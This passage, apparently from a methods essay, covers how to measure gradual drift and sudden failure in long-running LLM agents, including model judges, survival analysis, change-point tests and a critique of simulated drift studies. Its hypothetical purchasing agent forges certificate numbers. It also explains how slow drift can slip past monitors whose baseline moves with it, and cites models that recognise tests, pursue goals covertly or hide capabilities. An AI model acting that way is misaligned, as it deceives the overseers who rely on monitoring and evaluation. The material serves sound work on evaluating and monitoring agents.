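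The questionnaire passed the usual tests of internal consistency, but its scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55, so noise in them doesn't explain the low figure. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less cautious than the average model, while people rated it slightly more cautious than average. These comparisons are between models, so a questionnaire might still track changes within one agent, but that would need to be shown.

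Models' choices are a steadier measure of their values than their questionnaire answers. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and gave ten models four possible actions at a time, each representing a different value. The models also filled in a standard questionnaire about the same values. The correlation between choices and questionnaire scores was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people. Rewording the instructions changed the questionnaire scores by 9.3 percent on average but the choices by only 2.5 percent, so a small drift would be easier to detect in the choices.

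However, the ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or higher. They may share the same values, or the test may be too coarse to distinguish agents that would behave differently at work. The choices also had no consequences for the models.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) includes a question that can make the two instruments comparable: of 100 similar situations, "in how many would you prioritize Value A over Value B?" If the purchasing agent answers 90 and then picks the clean mill in 60 of 100 test orders, the gap is 30 points. The engineers should test copies of the agent, because the test orders would otherwise become part of its history.

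### Probabilities behind the choice

The divergence that Dongre and colleagues used needs no questionnaire or judge, but a violation may barely change its average. Suppose an order form has 500 tokens and the agent's predictions normally diverge from the reference by 0.05 per token. If the agent forges a certificate number and the divergence rises to 5 on two tokens, the average rises only from 0.05 to 0.07.

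The engineers can learn more by recording how likely the model is to name the uncertified mill each time the agent is about to choose one. This probability might rise from 1 to 30 percent over several weeks while every order still goes to a certified mill. That would be direct evidence of a gradual shift behind acceptable behaviour. The measurement requires access to the model's output probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

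### Model judges and checked actions

Model judges can read far more text than people can, but they need to be validated against human ratings. A simple percentage of agreement is misleading when violations are rare. If people consider 95 percent of orders acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 95 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

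Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that approves everything, both are 0.95 and κ is zero. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, a judge sorted agents' explanations into seven categories and reached a κ of 0.83 on 200 explanations that two of the researchers checked. The researchers sampled equally from every category, so the check also covered the rare ones.

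Agreement between models is weaker evidence. For a trait Contreras calls responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who used the judges to validate the questionnaire would have been wrongly reassured. This result is only suggestive because it comes from 25 models and a single test with a p-value of 0.04.

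Even an accurate judge can hide drift when violations are rare. Suppose a judge catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of acceptable orders. If 50 of 10,000 orders are violations, it flags about 246 orders, most of them wrongly. If violations triple to 150, it flags about 340, an increase of only 38 percent. The judge's error rate may also change as an agent's replies become longer. Human raters should therefore check samples from early and late in the run, and the judge should receive the orders shuffled and without dates.

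A program that looks up each certificate number at the issuing office avoids most of these problems, but it covers only the rules somebody has written down. Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) could check by rule nine of the twelve types of instruction in *One Battle After Another*, their test of how long models keep following changing instructions. They used a judge for the other three, such as instructions to make a reply suit a certain age group.

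Researchers also can't tell from logs why an agent failed. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, agents could take one marshmallow at any time or wait 20 steps for two. Of the agents that gave in early, 42.6 percent cited impulse or craving, compared with 16.0 percent of those that gave in late. Among the late group, 19.7 percent cited fatigue or boredom. The researchers think the models most likely reproduced the way people talk about waiting, and don't conclude that the models got tired.

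### How scoring can create a jump

Suppose a run counts as a success only if all 20 of its actions comply with the rules, and each action complies independently with probability p. As with the 40-step tasks described earlier, small errors multiply, and the chance of success is p²⁰:

| Compliance per action | Runs in which all 20 actions comply |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 90% | 12% |

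Compliance falls by nine points and success by 70. The distortion is greatest when compliance is nearly perfect. A drop in compliance from 100 to 99 percent lowers success by 18 points, while a drop from 90 to 89 percent lowers it by about two. An agent that complies perfectly for weeks and then slips slightly will therefore appear to collapse.

The same problem was central to an earlier debate about whether language models gain abilities abruptly as they grow larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the apparent jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. A model tested on addition, for example, gets no credit unless every digit is right. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, the models improved gradually with size.

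Other researchers replied that some jumps remain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests during training. Performance began to rise once the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain level. This also happened with continuous metrics, such as the probability the model gave to the correct answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites tasks such as modular arithmetic where the jump still appears under a different metric. It also shows that a test for jumps can miss one. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent for four models of increasing size do not meet one test's cut-off for a jump, despite the rise from 20 to 90 percent.

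This debate is about differences between models or stages of training, not changes in a running agent, but the same checks apply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing whether a claimed jump still appears when the metric, subset of tasks or prompt is changed, and whether a mechanism can explain it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looked for jumps in several continuous measures at the same point in training. For the purchasing agent, a break would be more convincing if the accepted surcharge and the probability of naming an uncertified mill both changed on day 61.

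All-or-nothing scoring doesn't always produce a sudden drop. In Jia and colleagues' test, GPT-5 followed 88.57 percent of individual instructions and followed every current instruction in 72.91 percent of turns. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 64.37 and 48.15 percent. The stricter score is about 16 points lower for both models, so it hardly changes the gap between them, probably because only a few instructions applied at once.

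A finer score can also be the wrong one, because a certificate number with nine correct digits out of ten is still forged. The company should count orders with forged numbers as violations, but use a continuous measure to find out whether the change that led to them was sudden.

### Measuring the time until failure

An average success rate doesn't show when runs fail. Time-to-failure analysis, which medical researchers developed to study patient survival, estimates the hazard at each step, meaning the chance that a run that has lasted that long fails there. The chance that a run survives to a given step is the product of its chances of getting through each earlier step.

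Some runs end before they fail, for instance because the money runs out. These are censored runs, and they still carry information, because a run that was stopped at step 40 shows that the agent lasted at least that long. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses them as follows:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

The product covers every step i up to t at which a run failed. dᵢ is the number of runs that failed at step i, and nᵢ is the number still running just before it.

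Suppose that of ten runs, one fails at step 20, one is stopped at step 40 and two fail at step 60. Survival after step 20 is 9/10, or 0.9. Stopping a run at step 40 doesn't change the estimate, but it leaves eight runs instead of nine. Two of the eight then fail, so survival after step 60 is 0.9 × 6/8 = 0.675. Counting the stopped run as a success would give 0.7. The error can be much larger when more runs are stopped. If five of ten runs are stopped at step 30 and two of the other five fail at step 60, the estimate is 0.6, but counting the stopped runs as successes would give 0.8.

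The method assumes that runs are stopped for reasons unrelated to their risk of failing. If engineers shut down agents that look suspicious, the remaining agents are safer than average and the estimate is too optimistic. Ten runs also leave the curve very uncertain. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) calculates that uncertainty with Greenwood's formula, a standard method for such curves.

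In the marshmallow experiment, the timing of failures varied by model. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, the agent waited to the end in 82.4 percent. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly constant hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the hazard peaked a second time late in the run, even though the remaining wait was getting shorter. Of these patterns, the late peak most resembles a delayed failure, but taking one marshmallow doesn't break a rule, and the study didn't measure whether the agents' priorities had shifted beforehand.

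Across all models, 6.2 percent of agents gave in at the first step, about a third of all failures. Some of this early peak may come from the agents' assigned roles. The odds of giving in at any given step were 8.65 times as high for agents told to act as a child as for those told to act as an adult, so the child agents tended to fail first. The paper also reports a median failure time of about 17 steps, which is incompatible with its average of 16.47 steps over all runs. Since 82.4 percent of runs lasted to the end, the failed runs must have been short on average to bring the overall average that low.

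The definition of failure can also create a peak in failures. Jia and colleagues ended a conversation after three failed turns in a row, so no conversation could end before turn 3. They report steep drops in survival around turns 4 and 11. If a model failed each turn independently with a probability of 40 percent, 6.4 percent of conversations would end at turn 3 and 4.1 percent of the remainder at turn 4. The rule alone could therefore explain part of the first drop, but it doesn't explain the second, which they attribute to the growing number of topics and instructions.

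### Time-to-Inconsistency

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) used time-to-failure analysis in *Time-to-Inconsistency* to compare sudden and gradual change directly. They asked nine models 700 questions from 39 subjects and kept the conversations that began with a correct answer. A user then challenged the model up to eight times, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or suggesting a wrong answer. A conversation counted as failed when the model first gave an incorrect answer. The data cover 36,951 turns.

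The researchers measured drift in the user's messages, not in the model's priorities. They converted each message into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated the distance between consecutive messages as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. They then summed these distances from the start of the conversation to get cumulative drift.

Large shifts between consecutive messages were associated with a much higher risk of failure, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. Conversations with high cumulative drift had a lower risk, and in a second type of statistical model they lasted an estimated 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. Li and colleagues suggest that language models adapt to gradual change.

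The evidence for this adaptation is weak. Cumulative drift can only grow, so a conversation that lasts eight turns will usually have a larger total than one that fails at turn 2. The second model uses summaries of whole conversations, so it is particularly prone to mistaking this effect of longer survival for its cause. The first model compares conversations at the same turn, but those that have survived large shifts may be the ones in which the language model was surest of its answer. Another result in the paper is the opposite of a protective effect: the quarter of conversations with the highest cumulative drift has a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group.

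The effect of abrupt shifts is also hard to isolate. The user's challenges came from eight fixed templates, so the distance between two messages depends on which template followed which. A message that proposes a wrong answer may be both far from "Are you sure?" and especially persuasive.

Li and colleagues also built a monitor that estimates the probability of failure within the next two turns:

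risk = 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t)

In 140 test conversations, the monitor warned before 76 percent of the 88 failures, with a median lead of two turns. It raised false alarms in 19 percent of the 52 conversations that didn't fail. A simpler monitor based only on drift warned before 62 percent of failures and had a false alarm rate of 32 percent. It is unclear why the test included only 140 conversations, since the researchers say they set aside a fifth of the data for testing, which should be more than 800.

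About 87 percent of the conversations with an alarm failed, but this share was so high only because failures were common in this test. If one conversation in 100 failed and the monitor was otherwise equally accurate, only about 4 percent of the conversations with an alarm would fail. The monitor also receives the model's name and the question's subject and difficulty, so it may give some warnings because a weak model is facing a hard question, which was already true at the start.

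### Testing for a break within a run

Survival curves show when runs fail, but not whether an individual agent changed abruptly. To check that, researchers can fit a smooth description and a change-point description to each run and compare them. In the smooth description, the measure follows a line or a gently bending curve. In the change-point description, it follows one line up to some day c and a different line afterwards.

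The change-point description will usually fit better, even if there was no break, because the researcher can choose c after seeing the data. The engineers should therefore compare the descriptions on data that neither was fitted to, for example by hiding every fifth day, fitting both to the remaining days and seeing which predicts the hidden days better. They should do the same with runs that never failed and with simulated data without a break. If the procedure finds breaks in 30 percent of these comparison cases, finding them in 35 percent of the failed runs is only weak evidence of real breaks.

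The smooth alternative has to be flexible enough. Suppose the surcharge the agent accepts falls from 10 to 7 percent over 60 days and is zero for the next 40. A straight line misses these values by 1.7 percentage points on a typical day, so almost any other curve would beat it. An S-shaped curve allows a fairer test:

y(t) = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^((t − c)/w))

Here U and L are the levels before and after the change, c is its midpoint and w is its width. The middle 80 percent of the change takes about 4.4w days. If w is half a day, that is about two days, which is sudden compared with the 60 days before it. If w is 10 days, it is about six weeks. Estimating w avoids classifying every run as either smooth or broken.

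Researchers should look for a sudden break in each run before averaging the runs, because breaks on different days average out to a smooth slope. To combine runs, they can count the day of failure as day zero in each one and average the measurements for each day before it. Song and Cai did this with the steps before an agent's first invalid action.

But aligning the runs can itself create a jump. Suppose every order has an independent 10 percent chance of being a violation. If the engineers align the runs on the first violation, the average violation rate is 0 percent on every earlier order, 100 percent on the aligned order, and 10 percent again on the next, even though the agent hasn't changed. The day of failure should therefore come from one measure, such as violations, and the evidence of drift from another, such as the accepted surcharge. Runs that hadn't failed by the same day serve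 as the comparison group.

### Drift too slow to detect

Detecting a change during a run is harder than finding it afterwards. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested live detection on four simulated walking robots. Each robot had a model that predicted its next sensor readings, and a monitor looked for unusually large prediction errors. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an offset to the readings equal to ε times the number of steps since the drift began. The test covered 16 values of ε, with 80 runs for each combination of settings.

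The monitor went from almost never detecting the drift to almost always detecting it once ε passed a sharp threshold. This threshold appeared with three kinds of detector and three sizes of prediction model. It ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.012, depending on the robot and the detector.

The threshold is a jump between settings, and it probably depends on the length of the run. At ε = 0.0003 per step, the error accumulates to 0.21 over the remaining 700 steps. Drift at half that rate would take 1,400 steps to reach the same size, and the monitor might well detect it then. The monitor compared prediction errors with a fixed baseline from before the drift, so slow drift doesn't shift the baseline.

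Gradual drift can go undetected if the baseline moves with it. Suppose the surcharge a purchasing agent accepts falls by 0.05 points a day, and an alarm sounds when the surcharge is 0.5 points below its average over the previous ten days. The difference stays at 0.275 points, so the alarm never sounds, however far the surcharge falls. If the alarm instead compared the surcharge with its value on day 1, it would sound on day 11.

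Hong also found that no detector flagged errors that rose and fell in a regular cycle, and concluded that the prediction errors contained no trace of such drift. But the cyclical drift was much smaller than the steady drift. At ε = 0.01, it never exceeded 0.01, while the steady drift reached 7 by the end of the run. Size may not fully explain why the detectors missed the cyclical drift, since the largest cyclical errors reached 0.5, more than some detectors needed to flag a steady drift.

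Standard change-point tests did poorly for a different reason. One of them, CUSUM, adds up how far observations deviate from their expected level and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. It gave false alarms in more than 95 percent of cases without drift. Hong explains that such tests assume constant background noise, but the prediction errors varied over time even in normal operation. An agent whose workload changes from week to week could cause the same problem, so engineers would need to set the limit using runs without drift.

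Some failures happened before the detectors could give a warning. At ε = 0.05, the one-legged robot fell after 25 steps on average, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The robot was already unstable, falling in about half of its runs even with almost no drift, so the result shows how little time a monitor may have when an agent has no margin for error. It is weaker evidence about agents that can absorb small deviations for weeks.

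## What must a simulation be like to support a claim about frequency?

A simulation can show how often agents drift only if real models act in it and its author hasn't decided in advance that they will drift. In some simulations, the programmer writes an equation for how an agent's behaviour changes, so the results show what follows from that assumption. In others, language models read information and choose actions, and they may or may not drift. These simulations can yield an observed rate, but it holds only for the models and setting tested.

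### Assumed and observed drift

A short equation shows how much an assumption can decide. Let Lₜ be the stability an agent has lost by step t, on a scale where 1 means all of it:

Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ + a + bLₜ

Here a is a steady push and b is the strength of the feedback. With a = 0.0014 and b = 0.0029, the agent loses about 0.08 per 50 steps during the first hundred steps and 0.19 per 50 steps between steps 300 and 400. With b = 0, it loses 0.07 per 50 steps throughout. With b = −0.0029, the total loss levels off near 0.48. So the sign of b determines whether drift speeds up, stays steady or slows to a stop. Because the programmer chose that sign, we can't learn which sign real agents have by running the program, however many times we run it.

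Simulations of this kind still have uses. The cubic equation described earlier shows that a fold requires feedback, and researchers can use simulated data with a known break to test whether a statistical method finds it. They can also use simulations to make predictions about real agents if they measure the parameters first. De Marzo and colleagues, for example, estimated the pull of the majority from language models' responses and then checked the predicted outcomes in groups of models.

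Simulations in which models act also contain assumptions. In the trading study, the agents chose the stocks themselves, but the researchers had designed the environment to encourage the agents once they bought the wrong ones. The same model could produce a different rate in a different environment.

### What *Agent Drift* simulated

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most specific figures on the timing of drift. It covers 847 simulated multi-agent workflows: 412 in office automation, 289 in financial analysis and 146 in compliance monitoring. Each ran for between 5 and 1,847 interactions, with a median of 127. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and the decline then accelerated.

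Nothing in the paper indicates that a language model made the decisions in these workflows. Rath "modeled" the systems with the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and set the correct answers through simulation parameters. The paper contains no prompts, transcripts or counts of model calls. It also doesn't give the equations for how an agent changes, so readers can't tell which assumption produced the acceleration.

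Rath mostly makes clear that the results are simulated. The abstract describes simulation and theoretical modelling, and the tables give "projected" results. But the limitations section states that the study evaluated systems built on GPT-4 and Claude 3, and that its data come from financial services. Rath also writes that the fall in success "validates" agent drift as a critical concern, but a simulated fall can't do that if the simulation assumes that agents deteriorate.

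The p-values for the differences in performance, all below 0.001, don't support a claim about frequency either. They indicate that the groups differ by more than chance within the simulation. If the program makes drifting agents perform even slightly worse, the difference will become significant with enough runs.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath measures drift with an Agent Stability Index, a weighted average of four scores:

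ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B

C covers the consistency of an agent's answers, T its use of tools, I its coordination with other agents, and B its "behavioral boundaries", which include the length of its output and how often people have to correct it. Each score is the average of three measures on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. The index uses the first 20 interactions as a baseline and is calculated over windows of 50.

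The paper uses three different cut-offs:

| Index | How long | Use in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.85 | Not stated | "Detectable drift", the basis of the median of 73 interactions |
| Below 0.75 | Three windows in a row | The rule for detecting drift in a running system |
| Below 0.70 | More than 100 interactions | A drift case, used to classify types of drift |

Rath gives no evidence that anything changes at these values, so they are best read as alarm settings.

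The index measures change, which may be harmless, and it can miss serious failures. If people had to override every decision an agent made and everything else stayed stable, the index would fall only to 0.93. If the purchasing agent moved all its orders to uncertified mills, the change might show up mainly in the values it enters on the order form. Even if the measure that tracks those values dropped to zero, the index would still be 0.92. If the company replaced its ordering software, all three tool measures could drop to zero, lowering the index to 0.75, even though the agent was doing nothing wrong.

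The index also overlaps with the harms Rath attributes to drift. Systems with an index below 0.70 needed 216 percent more human interventions than those above 0.85 and had almost six times as many conflicts between agents. But interventions and agreement between agents are components of the index, so sorting systems by the index partly sorts them by these outcomes. The comparison also leaves out every system between 0.70 and 0.85, which makes the contrast larger.

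### Do the figures fit together?

The numbers are hard to reconcile even as descriptions of a simulation. Rath reports that the index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400, a total loss of 0.54 over the two periods. An index that started at 1 would therefore be down to 0.46 by interaction 400, even if it held steady between interactions 100 and 300. Yet the four component scores reportedly fell by only 45 to 46 percent over 500 interactions, which would leave the index at about 0.54.

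The earlier and later rates may describe different sets of workflows. Half of the workflows had 127 interactions or fewer, so the later rate comes from a minority that ran much longer. If financial analysis workflows drifted fastest and ran longest, the average decline would speed up even if the decline within each workflow did not.

Short workflows also affect the share that drifted. By 500 interactions, the reported share was 53.2 percent in financial analysis, 39.7 percent in compliance and 31.8 percent in office automation. Applying these percentages to all 847 workflows gives about 343 cases, almost exactly the 342 that the paper classifies, so the short workflows seem to have been counted as free of drift. But a drift case requires more than 100 interactions below 0.70, and a workflow of 127 interactions could hardly include that many. If all the cases came from the longer half of the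 workflows, the share there would be about 80 percent. A survival analysis that treated the short workflows as censored would avoid this problem.

A quarter of the onsets fall at or before interaction 52, which is also puzzling because the first window ends at interaction 70 if it starts after the baseline.

### How such figures travel

Other papers have cited these results as if they were observations. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a system for monitoring agents while they work. Under the heading "Anchoring to observed data", they write that Rath "simulates 847 workflows and documents" a 42 percent reduction in task success, with a median onset at 73 interactions. They mention the simulation, but the heading and the verb "documents" present its output as data about real agents.

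The sentence also combines two results that use different cut-offs. The onset at 73 interactions is for an index below 0.85, while the lower success rate is for systems below 0.70. The success rate falls from 87.3 to 50.6 percent, a drop of 37 percentage points, or 42 percent in relative terms.

Marín and Chaudhary use the figures to support a claim that an unprotected agent will cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations of its "first observed breakpoint". Rath counts 73 interactions from the start of a workflow to the first detectable drift, so that figure doesn't measure the time from a breakpoint to a violation. The second source for the claim is the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*, in which researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. Those cases involve real models, but they can't show how soon an agent fails when nobody is attacking it.

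Chu (2026) gives a second figure in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, writing that simulations by Lam and colleagues suggest that behaviour diverges significantly after about 1,000 interactions. Chu cautions that this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The main text of the cited paper, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains neither a simulation nor this figure. The number may come from another version of the paper or from a mistaken citation.

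Lam and colleagues offer a mathematical bound instead. If each update to an agent's memory adds an error of at most ε, the total after T updates is at most Tε. This is an upper limit, so it would also hold for an agent that never drifted. The bound also soon stops being informative, because they measure drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between two vectors, a measure that can't exceed 2. With ε = 0.001, the bound reaches 2 after 2,000 updates and rules out nothing from then on. They hypothesize that drift grows linearly and propose to test this in runs of more than 100 turns.

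In a third case, the citing paper changed both the unit and the direction of a result. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, write that even Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed detectable drift in the trading simulation "after about 100,000 interactions". Arike and colleagues reported that their best agent, which used this model, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. They found some drift in every model, but not that it began at that point.

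An agent reaches 100,000 tokens much sooner than 100,000 interactions. In the trading study, 64 steps produced a little over 90,000 tokens, or about 1,400 per step. If each cardboard order used as many and the purchasing agent placed twenty orders a day, it would reach 100,000 tokens in less than four working days and 100,000 interactions in about twenty years.

### An experiment that would test the central claim

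To test whether slow drift leads to sudden failure, the engineers would have to run real models and decide before the first run what counts as drift and failure. They might define a violation as an order from a mill that the certificate office doesn't list, and a sudden failure as a change from almost no violations to mostly violations within two days. They would measure drift in copies of the agent, as a fall in the surcharge it accepts.

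The runs must continue well past the suspected breaking point. If that point is around day 60, the engineers could run every agent for 180 days. With a constant 1 percent chance of failure per day, failures would occur throughout the run, and 55 percent of agents would survive to day 60 and 16 percent to day 180. A threshold would instead produce a cluster of failures around day 60. The engineers should also let agents continue after their first violation, to see whether it was an isolated mistake or part of a lasting change.

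Several comparison groups would help to identify the cause:

| Group | Treatment | What a different failure rate would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start | New agents begin on day 55 with the same offers and a short factual summary | The agent's history matters |
| Shuffled history | Agents receive the same past days in random order | The order of events matters, as well as their content |
| Rebuilt notes | Software rewrites the agent's notes each week from an unaltered log | Changes in the notes contribute to failure |
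| Constant pressure | The uncertified mill's discount never changes | Rising pressure matters, beyond the passage of time |

If shuffling the history puts a delivery before its order, the agent may fail because the record makes no sense, so the engineers should shuffle whole days and correct the dates. Equal failure rates in the shuffled group wouldn't rule out drift, since thirty favourable notes about a dirty mill may have the same effect in any order. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found this for memory in their email agents.

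The weekly rewriting comes from a safeguard that Lam and colleagues propose. In their example, a user likes mildly spicy food, but after repeated summaries the agent's notes record a love of very spicy food, and the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. Rewriting the notes from the original conversation would correct them. In the experiment, this would remove one way drift can accumulate without changing the market.

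To test for hysteresis, the engineers could raise the uncertified mill's discount from 5 to 25 percent in steps of 5 points, then lower it again the same way. At twenty working days per level, this takes 180 working days. While lowering the discount, they should add the certificate rule to some copies' prompts again to tell a fold from a lost rule.

The engineers should repeat the experiment with several models and in several environments, such as purchasing, programming and customer service. At least one environment shouldn't reward the agent for drifting. If sudden failures occur only where the environment's feedback encourages them, the finding is about the effect of that feedback.

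Researchers should report every run, including those that crashed or ended without incident. A single representative run, like those published for Emergence World, can't show how often its outcome occurs. Researchers may have good reasons to select runs, but they need to state the rule they used. Arike and colleagues did so for their test of switching goals, where they used prompting and resampling to ensure that agents entered the second phase with more than 95 percent of their portfolio in the temporary goal's stocks. The drift they measured therefore applies to agents that had followed the first goal closely.

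### From simulation to deployment

Even a well-run experiment gives the wrong rate for deployment if its situations are unusually difficult. The overall failure rate is

P = Σ wᵢpᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of situations of type i and pᵢ is the failure rate in them. Suppose the purchasing agent breaks the rule on 10 percent of days with a very tempting offer and on 0.1 percent of other days. If half the simulated days include such an offer, it fails on about 5 percent of days. If only one real day in a hundred does, it fails on 0.2 percent. The agent is the same in both cases, but the rates differ by a factor of 25.

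Most experiments on drift use situations deliberately chosen to be difficult. In the trading study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the messages that pushed agents away from their goals, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each random seed drew a different selection from this pool. Twenty seeds therefore show how much results vary across these messages, but not how often a real fund manager would receive similar ones. The company could estimate its own frequencies by sampling days from its past orders, and test rare but dangerous situations separately.

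A simulation can also make harmful options unusually easy to reach. The Emergence World agents had working tools for theft and arson, so an agent could burn down a building with a single request. Listing such a tool may itself give agents the idea of using it. To measure this effect, the engineers could list the uncertified mill in the order form for some agents, mention it only in an old email for others, and leave the rest to find it through a search.

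Removing every obviously harmful tool from a simulation can lead to the opposite error, undercounting failures. Chu describes agents that gain more access than anyone intended through a series of individually permitted steps. Marín and Chaudhary describe five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, which look normal one by one but together may be an attempt to avoid a reporting limit. Counting only single forbidden actions would miss both kinds of failure.

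A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises the test in half of the runs and behaves perfectly in those, a true failure rate of 4 percent appears as 2 percent. Chu argues that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agent that behaves well under test conditions and badly elsewhere. This follows from how the survey defines such agents, and doesn't indicate how common they are. Arike and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which models with a strong goal pursued it covertly and hid their capabilities.

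An agent that realises partway through a long run that it is in a simulation could falsely appear to reach a tipping point. The purchasing agent might treat its mills as real for weeks, then notice that the same three delivery problems keep recurring and conclude that the market is simulated. If it then stopped checking certificates, its log would show a long period of good behaviour followed by a sudden, lasting failure. But its priorities might not have changed, because a false certificate harms nobody in a simulated market.

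The engineers could check for this by asking copies of the agent every ten days whether they think the market is real. The answers may be unreliable, so the engineers should also vary the realism directly, for example by replaying actual offers and delivery messages to some agents and invented ones to others. Before giving the agent control, they could let it process each day's real orders alongside the human buyer without sending any of its own. That would give it realistic situations in their natural proportions, but would leave out any feedback between its orders and the mills' behaviour.

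## How many runs does a claim about frequency need?

To show that an agent fails in fewer than 1 percent of runs, researchers need about 300 runs without a failure. Ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. Comparing two similar failure rates takes hundreds of runs in each group. The runs must also be independent and long enough to reach the point where a failure might occur.

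### When no run fails

Suppose each run fails with probability p, whatever happens in the others. The chance that n runs all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this shortcut, the rule of three, in a medical journal in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations.

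| Runs, none of which fails | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

By the same equation, researchers need 29 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 10 percent, 299 if it is 1 percent and 2,995 if it is 0.1 percent.

In 240 runs of Arike and colleagues' trading study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after its goal switched. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate, averaged over all the conditions tested, is 1.2 percent. For a single condition with 20 runs, the limit is 14 percent.

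An upper limit is different from a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the rate of such reactions. But the old agent caused them in only 0.15 percent of patients, and using a prior estimate based on that experience lowers the limit to 0.11 percent.

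The result depends heavily on the prior. Even among priors meant to express ignorance, the upper limit after ten clean trials ranges from almost zero to 24 percent. A new kind of agent has no record like the old contrast agent's, so a low estimate after a few clean runs would mostly reflect the researcher's assumptions.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper limit in further calculations. In their example, a newborn tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The calculated chance that she had the disorder was less than 2 percent using the upper limit for the rate of false alarms, but 5.3 percent using their best estimate of that rate. An engineer who assumes the highest plausible rate of false alarms for a safety monitor would likewise underestimate the chance that its first alarm is real.

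### When some runs fail

The textbook interval for a failure rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the share of runs that failed. It works poorly for small samples. With no failures in ten runs, the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the researcher knew that the agent never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated results for which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 observations, the supposed 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also did badly.

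They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Failures | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 1 of 10 | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% |
| 3 of 20 | −1% to 31% | 5% to 36% |
| 15 of 100 | 8% to 22% | 9% to 23% |

An agent that fails in 3 of 20 runs could plausibly have a true failure rate of 1 in 20 or of more than 1 in 3.

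When every run fails, the failure rate is as uncertain as the success rate is when the same number of runs all succeed. The all-Grok town collapsed in both editions of Emergence World. Even if the two editions had used the same model and rules, this result would be compatible with a collapse rate as low as 22 percent, since at that rate both runs would collapse about 5 percent of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

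### Comparing two groups

To find out whether drift causes failures, researchers have to compare failure rates, for instance between agents with their own notes and agents with restored ones. The power of such a comparison is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. *Statistical primer*, an introduction to sample-size calculations, gives this formula for the number of runs in each group:

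n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and p̄ is their average. The factor 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.842 sets the power at 80 percent.

| True failure rates | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|
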